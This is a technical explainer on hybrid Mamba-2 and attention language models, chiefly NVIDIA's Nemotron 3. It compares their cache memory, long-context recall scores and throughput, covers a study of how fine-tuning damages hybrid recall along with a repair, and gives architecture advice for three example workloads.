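*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) lists 23 Mamba-2, 23 mixture-of-experts and 6 attention layers in Nano, the smallest model, for a total of 52. A mixture-of-experts layer processes each token separately, using only a few of its many subnetworks, so it does not move information between tokens. Attention layers make up 12 percent of all layers and 21 percent of those that can move information between tokens.

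With the dimensions in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the Mamba-2 layers carry

$$23 \times 64 \times 64 \times 128 = 12{,}058{,}624 \text{ numbers}$$

or 24 MB at 16 bits each. Each attention layer has only two key-value heads. If these have a width of 128, as in Ultra, the cache grows by

$$2 \times 6 \times 2 \times 128 = 3{,}072 \text{ numbers per token}$$

which is about a twenty-first of Llama 3 8B's 65,536.

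| Tokens read | Nano's cache | Nano's recurrent state | Llama 3 8B's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 25 MB | 24 MB | 524 MB |
| 128,000 | 786 MB | 24 MB | 16.8 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 6.1 GB | 24 MB | 131 GB |

So the hybrid's memory still grows with the text, but far more slowly. Serving software may keep the recurrent state at 32 bits per number, which doubles the figures in the middle column. A page of technical notes titled *nemotron 3* says software does this because rounding errors compound from token to token. According to the notes, OpenAI's GPT-OSS needs less total memory than Nemotron on texts below a break-even length, because Nemotron has to hold its fixed state from the start.

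NVIDIA tested recall with RULER. These are scores for base models, before any training to follow instructions:

| | 64K tokens | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | not reported | 74.5 | 71.7 | 66.0 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 95.3 | 92.5 | 86.2 | 84.5 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 93.3 | 91.9 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 | 88.6 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
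| Mistral Large 3 | 90.1 | 55.8 | 35.5 | not reported | not reported |

The last three models rely on attention without Mamba layers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which gives all the scores except Nano's, also describes how NVIDIA trained Ultra for such lengths. At the end of pretraining, NVIDIA trained it on another 33 billion tokens, using texts of a million tokens in 92 percent of the steps. NVIDIA left RULER-style exercises out of that phase. After further training, Ultra scored 95 percent at a million tokens in NVIDIA's tests, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*.

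These results show that a model made mostly of Mamba-2 layers can recall facts from a million tokens back. They are weaker evidence about the value of the hybrid design, because the models differ in size, data and long-text training. Nano's predecessor, also a hybrid, scored 85.1 at 128,000 tokens, over ten points more than Nano, but NVIDIA found that the predecessor's score dropped abruptly between 512,000 and a million tokens.

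The speed comparisons need similar care. NVIDIA reports that, with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, Ultra generates text at 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times that of Kimi-K2.6, but only 1.6 times that of Qwen-3.5, which is also a hybrid. The architecture accounts for only part of these differences because Ultra ran on different serving software from the other models.

### When later training damages a hybrid's recall

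A hybrid relies on a few layers for lookup, so damage to those layers greatly impairs its recall. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took hybrids converted from Transformers and trained them further on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The models became better at reasoning but worse at recall. HypeNet-9B's accuracy on a needle task at 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2 to 9.4 percent.

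The repair takes no training. In each attention layer, it restores the query and key weights from before the new training, which determine which positions a head attends to, and leaves all other weights as they are. On a harder needle-in-a-haystack task at 256,000 tokens, this raised HypeNet-5B's accuracy from 65.4 to 76.4 percent, and the model kept most of its gains in reasoning. The recovery is good evidence that much of the damage is in how heads select positions.

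Their explanation for the damage is less secure. They model a written solution as a chain in which each step depends only on the one before, and prove that the training signal for an attention score then shrinks exponentially with distance:

$$g(\tau) \le C\,e^{-\tau/W}$$

Here τ is the distance in tokens and W grows with how long the chain's influence lasts, so training would sharpen the search for nearby tokens and neglect distant ones. The measured signal did fall off roughly exponentially. But Zhou and colleagues used the distance over which tokens tend to repeat as a stand-in for the chain's memory, and that distance was longer in mathematical solutions (about 172 tokens) than in ordinary prose (about 115). That alone would predict less neglect of distant tokens. The experiments also cover converted hybrids with linear attention, so it is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to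 a model like Nemotron 3, whose later training includes long texts.

As a precaution, anyone who fine-tunes a hybrid should run the same long recall test before and after, and keep the old query and key weights.

### Three jobs, three choices

A pure Mamba-2 or Mamba-3 model suits tasks that need only a running summary, such as reading an endless stream of machine messages and reporting how often each type of fault occurs. The model has to keep only a few totals, and its memory never grows. If it must also report each machine's current setting, it has to replace old values with new ones, so a delta-rule layer such as Gated DeltaNet is the better candidate. A suitable test is to change one setting several times, then ask the model for its latest value and for the value of a setting that never changed.

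The second job is one lookup in a log of 100,000 tokens, for example the error code of a particular request. If an ordinary text search can find the request number, the model needs to read only the lines around it. If the wording varies too much for that, and the question is known in advance, a recurrent model given the question before the log is worth trying. The trial should use real logs, with the answer near the beginning, in the middle and near the end. Pretrained Mamba-2 models may well fail it, given their poor results on phone books. A hybrid with Nano's layout would need 614 MB of cache for the log, plus 24 MB for its state. The total is about five times the 117 MB state of the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2, but on most hardware reliable lookup is well worth the extra memory. The pure model remains attractive when one machine has to follow hundreds of logs at once.

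The third job is to answer 1,000 questions about a directory of 5,000 names and numbers, with every digit correct. At 16 tokens per entry, the directory has 80,000 tokens. Rereading it for each question would mean processing 80 million tokens, while a pure Mamba model that reads it once has to keep every entry in its state. Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba models began to make errors after about 500 tokens of such a list, so this job calls for a model with attention layers. The hybrid can read the directory once, keep a 492 MB cache, and reuse it for every question. The test should use the full directory, count only complete numbers as correct, and run on the fine-tuned model that will do the work. If the hybrid still misses entries, the fallback is a Transformer, which would need a 10.5 GB cache for the same text if it had Llama 3 8B's layout.
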